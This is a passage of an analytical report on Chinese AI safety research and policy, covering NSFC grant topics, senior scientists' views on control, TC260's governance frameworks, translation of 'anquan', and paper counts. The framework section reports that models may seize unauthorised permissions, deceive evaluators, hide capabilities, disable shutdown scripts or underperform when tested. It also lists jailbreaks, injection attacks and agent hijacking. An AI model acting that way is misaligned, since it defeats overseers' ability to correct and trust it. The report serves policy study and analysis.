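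From 2022 to 2024, the plan included research on making AI resistant to attack. The 2022 topic, "safe and reliable next-generation AI", covered adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoors, unusual inputs and the protection of private data. NSFC's 2023 notice, *2023年度项目指南的通告*, moved adversarial examples and backdoors into a topic on privacy-preserving machine learning. *2024年度项目指南* (2024) put them back in a separate topic, which also covered ways to rate the fairness and reliability of data and models, including large models. None of these topics received the larger grants. The calls don't show which applications won, but if the foundation had spread its 2022 exploratory grants evenly across topics, about four would have gone to safe and reliable AI, worth some 3 million yuan in total.

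Much of the rest is science and engineering. Applicants under *2026年度项目指南* (2026) can propose a database of at least 100,000 designs for stellarator fusion reactors, a model that reads pathology slides from 100 medical centres, or AI for aircraft and space engines that leads to at least three working prototypes. In projects like these, "explainable" often means that a model shows scientists something about nature. The 2025 call, for example, included explainable methods that reveal the mechanisms of complex chemical reactions.

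Reliability appears throughout the plan, usually as an engineering target. In a 2026 project on world models, which predict how a physical scene will develop, predictions may violate constraints such as the conservation of energy no more than 5 per cent of the time. Some of the theory could also help safety researchers. The 2025 and 2026 calls include research on how large models memorise and reason, which is close to what interpretability researchers study. But no topic in the five calls concerns deception by AI systems or the loss of human control over them.

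The plan is therefore mainly about capability and scientific use, with reliability as a condition of both, and counting all of it as AI safety funding because "explainable" is in the title would be badly misleading. In late 2024 the foundation also announced a separate programme, described in NSFC's *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (2024), whose stated aims include research on AI governance and safety. Reading only the 2025 and 2026 calls could give the false impression that the foundation doesn't fund safety at all, when it may have moved safety elsewhere.

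The idea of combining knowledge with data has also become less prominent. It had its own exploratory topic in 2022 and 2023, and logic and rules featured in the first key topic in 2024 and 2025. By 2026 no topic was devoted to it, although several called for models with the laws of physics built in.

### Whether understanding a system is enough to control it

Zhang Bo expects third-generation AI to be explainable and robust, but he doesn't claim that these qualities would keep every future machine under control. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* (2026), a post on the newsletter Logogram, collects public statements by Zhang and two other senior scientists. Zhang sees a tension between intelligence and control, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become more intelligent. He has also warned that people will lose control of machines that surpass them,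 and said that such machines should be restricted.

Zhang worries more immediately about weak machines. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control only when robots approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He recommended thorough testing and supervision, from research through to use, against accidents, and the law and public opinion against deliberate misuse. He therefore treats better technology as only part of the answer, even for present systems.

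Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has written about machines that outthink people since 2015. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They listed three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". If the third is a separate danger, a machine could be fully interpretable and reliable and still escape control. Their countermeasures accordingly include alignment, control and common standards as well as better understanding.

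They were much less clear about how to do it. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, they suggested evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then called this extremely difficult and fell back on simulating an entire human brain. Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. By 2025 he argued for speeding up defences rather than holding back AI itself.

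Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, says that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the diagonal line it would make on a graph. He and his co-authors arrange safety methods on a ladder with three rungs. The bottom rung is training that makes a model behave roughly as intended, the middle rung is methods for intervening in the model, and the top rung is models that examine their own values and predict the consequences of their actions. The newsletter's author objects, fairly, that some of the entries, including mechanistic interpretability, are research goals rather than working techniques.

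None of the three thinks that understanding a system would be enough, but they differ over what else to work on. Zhang Bo wants a new kind of AI, while Zhou mostly wants to train and supervise the existing kind better. SafeWork-R1, the model Zhou presents as safe by design, uses fairly standard methods for training a reasoning model. Zhang Bo's approach would make more difference if it worked, but Zhou's can be tried on the models companies are building now.

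### Whether the experts mean it

Some American analysts doubt that China is having a serious discussion of these risks. At a congressional hearing in June 2025, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, said he suspected that "there is no parallel conversation going on in the PRC". A related suspicion is that the conversation exists mainly to reassure foreigners while Chinese developers press ahead.

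There are reasons to be wary of these warnings. Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party policy in public, and some may repeat a message they have been told to promote. Several of the best-known warnings were also addressed to an international audience. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan 2024) describes joint statements that Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, signed with Western scientists. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also notes that China had other motives for signing the declaration at the British AI summit in 2023, above all to keep its place in international discussions. That is evidence about the government, though, and scientists may have different reasons for what they say.

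The evidence contradicts Mahnken's version, in which the scientists' statements are a way of deceiving foreigners. Most of the statements by Zhang Bo, Huang and Zhou in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Zhang Bo published his 2020 article in a Chinese journal. In an interview with the Chinese outlet Knews about that year's World AI Conference, he called deep learning very unsafe and easy to fool. Huang's first article on the subject came out eight years before the British summit.

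The experts also disagree in public, which suggests they aren't all repeating an official line. Sheehan reports that at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao and Zhou called for an urgent shift of research towards safety, while Gao Wen of Peking University said AGI was a distant possibility. Yet in 2021 Gao had co-written a paper, apparently the same one as Huang's, which warned that a runaway AGI would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. Gao has also briefed the Politburo on AI, so these opinions can reach China's leaders.

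Speaking in Chinese doesn't prove sincerity, because a Chinese audience can include officials who award grants and companies that buy security products. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, so he shares its commercial interest in showing that AI is fragile. The newsletter's author thinks it plausible that some experts, especially those who came to safety recently and have said little of substance, took it up largely to be seen among the world's farsighted scientists. Scientists elsewhere have the same temptations. The post deliberately covers three of the most outspoken people, so it can't show how common their concerns are.

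The experts' work at their institutions is harder to fake than their speeches. Shanghai AI Lab does much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, so Zhou's call for balance has resources behind it. Huang has asked for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, though he doubted this was realistic, but BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. He may mean what he says and lack the money or authority to act on it. His speeches aren't enough to tell, even though he gave them in Chinese.

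## China's official safety frameworks and the word anquan

China's official AI Safety Governance Framework lists weak robustness and poor explainability among the risks of AI. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published a new version of the framework each September since 2024. TC260 also supplies an English text, whose writers had to choose between "safety" and "security" wherever the Chinese has *anquan* (安全), which covers both. These choices affect what the framework seems to be about.

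### The first version

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists "Risks of explainability" first among the risks from models and algorithms. TC260 explains that the inner workings of deep learning are complex and its outputs unpredictable, so people struggle to correct errors quickly or trace who is accountable for them. "Risks of robustness" comes third. Because deep neural networks are usually large and non-linear, "complex and changing operational environments or malicious interference" can reduce their performance or cause wrong decisions. This category covers accidental failures as well as attacks.

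TC260 describes the measures much more vaguely than the risks. It wants explainability to improve constantly, and it wants clear explanations of a system's internal structure and reasoning that accurately reflect how the system produces its results. Nobody can yet explain a large language model this way, even with Zhang Quanshi's interactions or the autoencoders from Fudan and Alibaba. For robustness, TC260 asks developers to adopt secure development standards, remove as many flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible, and "enhance robustness". It doesn't specify which attacks to test against or how often they may succeed, so it would be hard to show that a company had failed to comply.

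### What changed by 2026

According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, the 2025 framework kept the structure of the first version. The main changes were a more detailed classification of risks and principles for grading them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) treated version 2.0 as a standards roadmap that showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

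In a state television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng said that version 1.0 had concentrated on risks inherent in the technology and risks from its use, while version 2.0 paid more attention to knock-on effects, such as those on jobs and ethics. That is broadly right, but version 2.0 gave more prominence to concerns that were already in version 1.0, which mentioned employment and ended its list of risks with AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future".

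TC260's *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026) names the two risks as 可解释性不足 ("insufficient explainability") and 鲁棒性不强 ("robustness not strong"). These headings are clearer than the English ones in version 1.0, where "Risks of explainability" could suggest that explaining a system is dangerous. The text under the headings has hardly changed. Most of the revisions were to related problems, as the table shows.

| Problem | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
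|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | A separate entry under models and algorithms | Part of an entry on injection attacks, and again under robots' perception |
| Jailbreaks | A sentence about harmful inputs, under online content | Part of the same entry on injection attacks |
| Data poisoning | Tampering with training data | Also tampering with web sources, document libraries and agents' memories |
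| Agent hijacking | No entry | Hijacked goals, poisoned tools and polluted memories, under agents |

Someone who read only the entry on 鲁棒性 would therefore miss most of what researchers call robustness. The entry on injection attacks describes the harm as an attacker getting the model past its guardrails to produce 违法信息, "illegal information", which in China can include forbidden political content.

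The third version also deals with models that misbehave without an attacker. TC260 warns that a model may acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive its evaluators or hide what it can do. It mentions reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, or deliberately performed worse after detecting that they were being tested. Preventing loss of control is now one of five guiding principles. None of the four in version 1.0 was about control.

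Officials presented version 3.0 as more practical than its predecessors. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on the release, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes tests that change with the technology. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. This is more specific than a request to "enhance robustness", but it doesn't specify what counts as passing.

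### One word for safety and security

In English, people usually speak of safety when a system might harm someone and of security when someone might attack a system. Chinese writers can show which they mean by adding another word to *anquan* (安全). For example, 数据安全 is data security, and 功能安全 is functional safety, the engineering term for preventing dangerous malfunctions. Chinese also has a narrower word for security, *anbao* (安保), which nuclear experts use to distinguish nuclear security from nuclear safety. Writers on AI seldom use it, so 人工智能安全 can mean AI safety, AI security or both.

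On the cover of version 3.0, *anquan* appears in both the Chinese title and the committee's name. TC260 translates it as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the name.

The difference matters more in a full sentence. Version 3.0 has an entry on unreliable 安全 mechanisms, in which TC260 writes: 训练过程中安全对齐不充分，导致模型无法有效内化安全准则. A translator could put this into English in two ways:

- "Insufficient safety alignment during training leaves the model unable to internalise safety rules effectively."
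- "Insufficient security alignment during training leaves the model unable to internalise security rules effectively."

The first sentence seems to be about a model that hasn't learned to avoid harming people, and might interest someone who worries about catastrophic accidents. The second seems to be about a model that hasn't learned to protect data or resist intruders, which a company's cybersecurity department would probably handle. "Safety" is the better choice here because 安全对齐 is the usual Chinese for "safety alignment". But according to the same entry, people may also remove or bypass the 安全 mechanisms of open-source models, which is partly a security problem.

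Elsewhere, translating 安全 as "safety" would be plainly wrong. Both versions list the supply-chain risk that certain countries will use export controls to cut off chips and software. Few English speakers would expect an AI safety framework to cover American trade policy, but it fits easily under 安全. No single English word would suit the whole document, since even one sentence about AI-generated content in version 1.0 mentions threats to "the safety of citizens' lives and property, national security, ideological security".

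### How translators handle it

TC260 uses "safety" in the English title of its framework and "security" for the state's interests. The Foreign Ministry does much the same. In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), a ministry spokesman refers to the "AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0" and says that Beijing puts equal emphasis on AI development and security. Version 3.0 uses the same phrase in Chinese, 发展和安全并重. Someone reading only the English could take safety and security for two separate policies, but the Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both.

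Concordia AI uses "safety" in the titles of its survey and newsletter, which suits its focus on frontier models. TC260 also uses "safety", so Concordia's choice isn't a sign that it is making Chinese policy sound more familiar to Western safety researchers. For the industry associations' committees, whose work was mostly about content and data, Concordia wrote "safety and security".

Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, often keeps both meanings of *anquan*, "safety" and "security". In *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he uses a slash to translate the title of a report by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Elsewhere in the same issue he uses one word at a time, as in CAICT's "AI Safety benchmark" and "new AI security risks". The slash is the most faithful translation when the context doesn't settle the meaning, but it is awkward to read and leaves the reader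 to decide which meaning applies.

In the preface to *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT (2026) contrasts 人工智能安全 (AI anquan) with traditional cybersecurity and data security, and argues that the risks take more complex forms and are harder to test for. CAICT therefore sees AI anquan as broader or newer than protecting systems from hackers. Translating the term only as "AI security" would make that contrast harder to see.

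Other translators are less consistent. DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a notice from a regulatory news service, calls version 1.0 a "safety" framework in the headline and a "Security" framework in the summary. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, is about the "AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0", but a link on its page to earlier coverage reads "security governance framework". The Chinese engineers Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote a journal article on managing the risks of language models. Its English title translates 安全治理 as "Security Governance", while TC260 translates the same phrase as "Safety Governance". A foreign reader who saw only the English titles might think these documents were about different subjects.

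The same ambiguity arises when English documents are translated into Chinese. NCSC and CISA, the British and American cybersecurity agencies, published guidelines for "secure AI system development". The Chinese edition, *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024), translates "secure" as 安全, and its acknowledgements use the same word for "Safety" in the name of Stanford's Center for AI Safety. A Chinese reader could reasonably take the guidelines to be about safe AI.

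### Robustness and interpretability in Chinese

The usual technical word for robustness, 鲁棒性 (*lubangxing*), imitates the sound of the English "robust". TC260 uses it in version 3.0. Another term, 稳健性 (*wenjianxing*), means roughly "steadiness" and is common in statistics and economics, where it can describe a result that holds under different assumptions. Both can translate "robustness" in machine learning, so a search for only one of them will miss some papers.

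可解释性 (*kejieshixing*) literally means "the quality of being explainable". In English, TC260 uses "explainability", whereas Zhang Quanshi's group and most researchers who study the inside of neural networks use "interpretability". NIST, the American standards institute, uses "explainability" for how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means in context. The Chinese term doesn't make this distinction. A Chinese official who asks for 可解释性 could want an explanation that a bank customer can understand or research on circuits inside a language model.

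### The comparison with American documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these translation problems in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* by reading documents in the original languages. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, company white papers and papers released with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and labelled passages by the risk or policy discussed, which produced 430 quotations, 241 of them Chinese. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and resolved their differences by discussion. They rated the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it partly agreed but differed in important ways, and weak if most of it differed.

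Siddiqui and colleagues rated both interpretability and robustness as moderate. They found that Chinese documents tended to treat a lack of interpretability as a problem inherent in AI, while American ones were more optimistic about using interpretability in governance. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, wrote of an "interpretability risk". Siddiqui and colleagues were unsure whether Chinese authors meant the same thing by robustness as NIST, which defines it as a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances.

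TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework a few months after the study's analysis ended, and it helps answer the second question. TC260 includes both changing environments and malicious interference under robustness, which gives the term much the same scope as NIST does. The framework is also consistent with the finding on interpretability. All three versions come from a committee that starts from risks, and versions 1.0 and 3.0 both classify poor explainability as an inherent risk.

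That fit may partly reflect the type of document. A list of risks will describe missing interpretability as a problem, while NIST's main document describes the qualities of a trustworthy system, so interpretability appears there as something useful. The sample is also unbalanced, with 13 Chinese company documents and only three American ones. Siddiqui and colleagues cite only NIST's framework for the American view of interpretability, which is a narrow basis for a claim about a whole country. They also caution that Chinese organisations don't regard the problem as unsolvable, and note that the industry ministry had linked interpretability to new ways of governing AI.

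The Chinese government released the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, after the study, which makes the plan a useful test of the finding. It calls for more investment in research and development and for more interpretable AI. A government that thought AI would always be opaque would have little reason to ask for this. The plan therefore counts against a strong reading of the finding, in which Chinese officials merely complain about black boxes. It is compatible with a weaker reading, in which officials treat interpretability as a research goal but do not use it to govern, for example by requiring a developer to explain a model before releasing it.

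The plan can't settle the question, because the Chinese government wrote it largely for an international audience. Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations so that they could study what each government tells people at home. In version 1.0 of its framework, which has a domestic purpose as well as an international one, TC260 also asks developers to improve explainability. The difference between the two countries is probably one of emphasis. In Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, Brian Tse of Concordia similarly says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

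These sources overlap. The study took some of its Chinese documents from Concordia's 2023 survey, and Jeffrey Ding co-wrote the study. Much of its American evidence is also out of date because it came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded.

### What an official mention proves

The TC260 framework lists weak robustness as a risk, which shows that its drafters know about the problem and think it deserves attention from companies and regulators. The framework isn't binding law, but Wen Yuheng expects regulators to judge companies against it when supervising them, and he thinks companies that follow it will earn more trust from customers. A researcher could also cite it in a grant application.

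A mention in the framework is poor evidence that the framework caused any particular research. The Tsinghua group published its momentum attack seven years before version 1.0, and Fudan's Llama Scope came out about a month after it, far too soon to be a response. Researchers can also influence officials. *人工智能安全框架（2020年）*, CAICT (2020) lists RealAI, the Tsinghua spin-off, first among the outside organisations that helped write it. The drafting group includes a 董胤蓬, the Chinese form of Dong Yinpeng's name. Dong has given RealAI as an affiliation, so this is very probably the same person. If officials learned about adversarial examples from the people who study them, a mention in an official text partly reflects research that already existed.

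The yearly updates also serve an institutional purpose. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, reports that TC260 brought together state bodies, research institutes and companies to draft version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article about the previous version, argues that the annual releases help the regulator keep its influence over AI policy. A new edition therefore doesn't necessarily mean progress on the problems in the old one.

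Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data and technical support centre, one of the bodies that drafted version 3.0, told state television in September 2026 that regular professional testing was still lacking in three areas: contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The first two had been on TC260's list for two years. CAICT and some companies do test models, but Wang's comment, reported by 央广网, shows that being on the list had not made such testing routine.

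A technical standard can be stronger evidence because it may specify what a tester must do. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a 2023 Chinese standard for machine learning security, GB/T 42888, that calls for attacks ranging from black-box tests to ones in which the attacker fully controls the model's internals. The "T" in the number marks a recommended standard, although they present it as a government requirement. According to Outlook India, China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents. If the final text sets a test for hijacking and a maximum attack success rate, outsiders will be able to ask which products passed.

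## Counting Chinese safety papers from abroad

Paper counts seem to be more direct evidence of what Chinese researchers work on than official documents, which show what officials want them to work on. But the published counts differ widely. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that Chinese researchers were producing nearly 15 safety papers a month by spring 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counted 6,772 Chinese safety articles from 2019 to 2024, an average of about 94 a month. Both figures could be right, because Concordia and ETO define a safety paper differently.

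Toner and Acharya of CSET, the Georgetown centre that also runs ETO, published another count in 2022. An online tracker launched in 2026 also counts papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

| Count | What qualifies | Language | Unit | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya, 2022 | Papers in citation clusters about robustness, interpretability or reward learning | Any, including Chinese | Paper in a cluster | Fast growth in robustness, far behind the US in interpretability |
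| ETO, 2019–2024 | Research on making AI work as intended with few harmful side effects | English title or abstract | Article with at least one author at a Chinese organisation | 6,772 articles, 12% of the world total |
| Concordia, April 2023 to May 2024 | Safety research on frontier models | Not specified in the survey | Paper or preprint with a substantial Chinese contribution | From 6 to nearly 15 a month |
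| Conference tracker, 2019–2026 | Papers that a language model classifies as AI safety | English | Accepted conference paper | No figure by country |

### Clusters of citations

CSET had sorted the world's research into clusters of papers that cite one another, so Toner and Acharya looked for clusters about safety instead of judging papers one at a time. They searched for phrases such as "adversarial example" and "safe exploration", and for words beginning with "interpretab". In 42 clusters, at least 5 per cent of the papers used one of these terms and at least half were about AI. They read titles from these clusters, then a random sample of abstracts, and kept eight clusters containing 15,197 papers. Three of these, with 6,154 papers, were about robustness, and two, with 5,004, were about interpretability. The other three covered reward learning, in which a system works out its goal from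 people's behaviour or feedback.

This method can find a paper that never uses the expected terms, because its citations place it among papers that do. It also brings in irrelevant papers, which Toner and Acharya estimated made up between 4 and 21 per cent of each robustness or interpretability cluster. They also missed relevant papers in clusters about other subjects. For example, they left out a cluster of 548 papers on language processing because only about 16 per cent of the papers they sampled from it clearly concerned interpretability. Most of the Fudan and Alibaba work on language models came later, but the same rules might have excluded it if it fell in a similar cluster.

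The number of robustness papers from the United States and China grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, but American papers still clearly outnumbered Chinese ones. In interpretability, the European Union was a close second to the United States, and China was much further behind. Toner and Acharya give the national totals only as lines on a chart, so readers can see the ranking but can't calculate a precise ratio.

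This count is the only one of the four known to have drawn on CNKI, China's main commercial database of Chinese-language journals and theses. As a check, Toner and Acharya searched for Chinese translations of their terms and found no further clusters. They concluded that Chinese researchers on these topics either publish in English or cite enough English work to end up in the same clusters. That inference is reasonable for any large body of research, but the check was informal and could find only whole clusters, so it would have missed a few hundred Chinese articles scattered among papers on other subjects.

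The study is now useful mainly as a historical record. CSET rebuilt its clusters in August 2021, before the study came out, so nobody can repeat the original count exactly. Toner and Acharya do list the new clusters that most closely match the old ones.

### ETO's English-language articles

ETO's definition of safety research is deliberately broad. It includes robustness, explainability and alignment, but also bias, the testing of deployed systems and some research on how people interact with AI. A paper on whether a credit-scoring program treats women fairly would normally count. The definition leaves out research agendas, abstract arguments about ethics and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning.

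CSET staff labelled a set of articles by hand to show how the definition should apply. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept the rules that were right at least 74 per cent of the time when they marked an article as relevant. It used these rules to label a much larger set, trained a classifier on that set, and used the classifier to sort all the English-language AI articles in its collection. ETO calls the resulting numbers estimates.

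The table shows the figures from ETO for the two largest producers.

| 2019–2024 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Share of world total | 21% | 12% |
| Growth from 2019 to 2024 | 66% | 365% |
| Citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Articles among the most cited tenth | 1,643 | 916 |
| Share of the most cited tenth | 30% | 16% |

China's annual output grew by 365 per cent between 2019 and 2024, to 4.65 times its 2019 level. If both countries grew at a fairly steady pace, China's output rose from roughly 30 per cent of the American figure in 2019 to roughly 80 per cent in 2024. The six-year totals don't show this change, because they combine the years when China published little with the years when it had nearly caught up. A high growth rate can also reflect a small starting point. India's output grew by 1,481 per cent, but its total was only about a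 third of China's.

An article counts as one full article for each country where any of its authors work. A paper by one researcher at Tsinghua and one at the University of Texas adds one to the totals for both China and the United States, and so does a paper with ten authors in China and one in the United States.

ETO's *Documentation* warns readers to take special care with the figures for China. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies have made it difficult to obtain data on Chinese-language publications. This must lower China's total, but the count doesn't show by how much. Toner and Acharya's search suggests that the loss might be small for robustness and interpretability. It provides little evidence about subjects such as AI governance and fairness, which ETO includes but they did not look for.

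### What the most cited articles show

About 13.5 per cent of China's articles are among the most cited tenth, compared with 13.9 per cent of America's, so by this measure articles from the two countries are about equally likely to be widely cited. The United States has 30 per cent of the most cited articles and China 16 per cent, mainly because the United States publishes more.

Tsinghua has more highly cited articles than any other organisation, with 145, followed by Carnegie Mellon with 126. These make up about a quarter of Tsinghua's safety articles and a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's. However, Tsinghua's 145 articles average 163 citations each, the lowest among the ten leading organisations, while Carnegie Mellon's average 366. Tsinghua apparently publishes many articles that pass the citation threshold but fewer that far exceed it.

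Citations are an uncertain measure of quality. Researchers often cite an attack because they need one to compare with their own, as they still do with Tsinghua's momentum attack. A paper on explaining language models may get fewer citations because fewer people work on the subject. Researchers also tend to cite people they know, and ETO's tables don't separate Chinese from foreign citations of Chinese work.

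Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are among the ten companies with the most safety articles. Alibaba has 125, one more than Meta. However, Chinese developers publish few safety results for their own models.

### The unexplained fall in the American share

ETO has published three editions of these figures, each covering six years and starting a year later than the one before. *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023. The total for the latest edition is an estimate based on the national figures.

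| Period | All articles | US share | China's share | US share of most cited | China's share of most cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

These figures don't support the conclusion that American safety research has declined. Thirty per cent of the earlier edition's 45,000 articles is about 13,500 American articles, while the latest edition has 11,829, roughly 1,700 fewer. The only difference in the period covered is that the latest edition drops 2018 and adds 2024. For that alone to explain the fall, American researchers would have to have published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. Yet ETO reports that American output rose by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and that world output roughly quadrupled between 2018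 and 2023.

Something other than research activity must therefore have changed. ETO mentions several things that could affect the figures. The collection merges many sources, and ETO uses statistical models to assign articles to topics. Some articles also lack information about where their authors work, so they count towards the world total but may not count for any country. If the latest edition had more American articles with that information missing, the American share would fall even if nobody had published less. ETO doesn't say that this happened, and the last entry in its list of major changes is from November 2023, so the fall remains unexplained.

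A change in the data could also have hidden a rise or fall in China's share, so the steady 12 per cent figure isn't good evidence that the share stayed the same. Comparisons between countries within one edition are safer, as long as the gaps affect both countries about equally. The growth rates come from a single edition, but they would still be misleading if the missing information were concentrated in particular years. For example, if the American articles missing an address were mostly recent, actual American growth would have been higher than 66 per cent.

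### Concordia's frontier papers

*The State of AI Safety in China* counts far fewer papers. Concordia collected only papers and preprints on frontier models. It found an average of 6 a month in the seven months from April 2023 and nearly 15 a month in the next six. The total was roughly 130, fewer than ETO would attribute to China in two average months.

The rise from 6 to 15 probably came both from researchers taking up safety and from researchers who already worked on it switching to larger models. Suppose a laboratory published ten papers in 2022 on attacking image classifiers and ten in 2024 on attacking chatbots. Its work on safety would not have grown, but its contribution to Concordia's count would have gone from zero to ten. Chinese laboratories were turning to language models at the time for many reasons, so the count could have risen even if interest in safety had stayed the same.

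Alignment was the most common topic. Interpretability made up a much smaller share of papers than the other topics, partly because Concordia left out work on smaller models, such as the image classifiers that Zhang Quanshi's group studied.

Concordia's counts of key research groups are also misleading to compare. It listed 13 in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, but the number fell because Concordia had adopted a stricter rule, which required three frontier safety papers from the same senior researcher over the past year. It removed five groups, merged two others and added four. Concordia itself thought more Chinese groups were becoming interested in safety.

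These figures predate Fudan's Llama Scope and come well before Qwen-Scope, so they are weak evidence that Chinese researchers neglect interpretability now. AI Safety in China announced the latest edition of the survey, with an interactive website, in July 2026. The count is also so small that it depends heavily on a few institutions. According to ChinaTalk, Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about a tenth of the database, so a change in the lab's priorities could noticeably change the national figure.

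### Prizes and rankings as signs of quality

A count of papers doesn't measure their quality. To assess quality, *The State of AI Safety in China* checked whether the senior researchers behind the papers had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at one of nine machine learning conferences. It also checked whether they appeared in a citation-based ranking, by Stanford researchers, of the top 2 per cent of scientists in each field. In six of the 11 key groups, a senior researcher had an award or nomination, and in seven, at least one was in the ranking. Eight groups had one or the other, and Concordia concluded that these eight groups were likely to produce high-quality safety research.

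This is some evidence that able people were leading the work, but it is far from proof that the safety papers were good. Both measures cover a person's whole career, so someone could qualify through a 2015 prize for a better translation system or through citations of work on face recognition. The ranking counted citations only up to the end of 2022, before any of the papers in the survey appeared. The information about awards came from the researchers themselves.

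A big group can also meet the threshold fairly easily, since it needs only one decorated senior researcher. Concordia doesn't report how American safety groups, or Chinese groups outside safety, would do on the same test. If eight out of 11 is a normal pass rate for productive computer science laboratories, it doesn't show that safety attracts especially strong people. Two of the eight, ByteDance's team and Microsoft Research Asia, are also only loosely Chinese.

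Concordia calls these measures incomplete and slow to reflect new work, and advises readers to judge the papers for themselves. The database is small enough for that to be practical. A specialist could produce something more useful than a list of prizes by reading a random sample of 30 papers and checking whether each tested its method against a strong attacker and whether its code runs.

### The conference tracker

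The 2026 tracker used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese company's language model, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 by their titles and abstracts. It labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety papers. The annual number rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though NeurIPS had yet to announce its papers for that year.

The tracker must define safety much more narrowly than CSET does. Toner and Acharya found one cluster of 4,406 papers, almost all about adversarial examples and most of them published by 2020. The tracker has 298 papers on adversarial robustness in total and only nine safety papers of any kind from 2019. It has a separate class for reliability and explainability, which presumably includes many papers about fooling image classifiers or explaining their decisions. Since Chinese researchers did a lot of robustness work of that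 kind, the tracker probably leaves out much of what CSET credited to China.

The tracker also gives no totals by country. Its team checked the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text it could obtain for links to a chosen list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found a link for about 600. None of the organisations or funders the team names when presenting these results is Chinese. This part of the tracker mostly measures the influence of a network of laboratories and charities that barely exists in China. A safety paper from Fudan or Tsinghua would usually be among the other 1,700, along with papers from universities everywhere else.

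The tracker's data are public and each safety paper links to its conference page, so someone could add the authors' institutions and count the Chinese papers. That count would be a useful comparison with Concordia's database, because the tracker applies the same rules to every country. It would still leave out preprints, company reports and work presented at vision or language conferences.

In the tracker's international count, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at these conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Concordia found little Chinese interpretability research on frontier models in the year that followed, so China may have been slower than other countries to shift toward interpretability. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two counts use different rules and the conference total includes an unknown number of Chinese papers.

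### Four works under four sets of rules

The table applies each count's definitions to Tsinghua's momentum attack, Li and Zhang's 2023 paper on interactions, the Qwen-Scope paper and Zhang Bo's article on third-generation AI. The entries are judgments based on the published rules, except where a work's date or publication type settles the matter.

| Work | Toner and Acharya | ETO, 2019–2024 | Concordia, 2024 | Conference tracker |
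|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack (2017) | Almost certainly in | Out: too early | Out: too early, small models | Out: too early, different conference |
| Li and Zhang (2023) | Out: too late | Almost certainly in | Out: small models | Uncertain |
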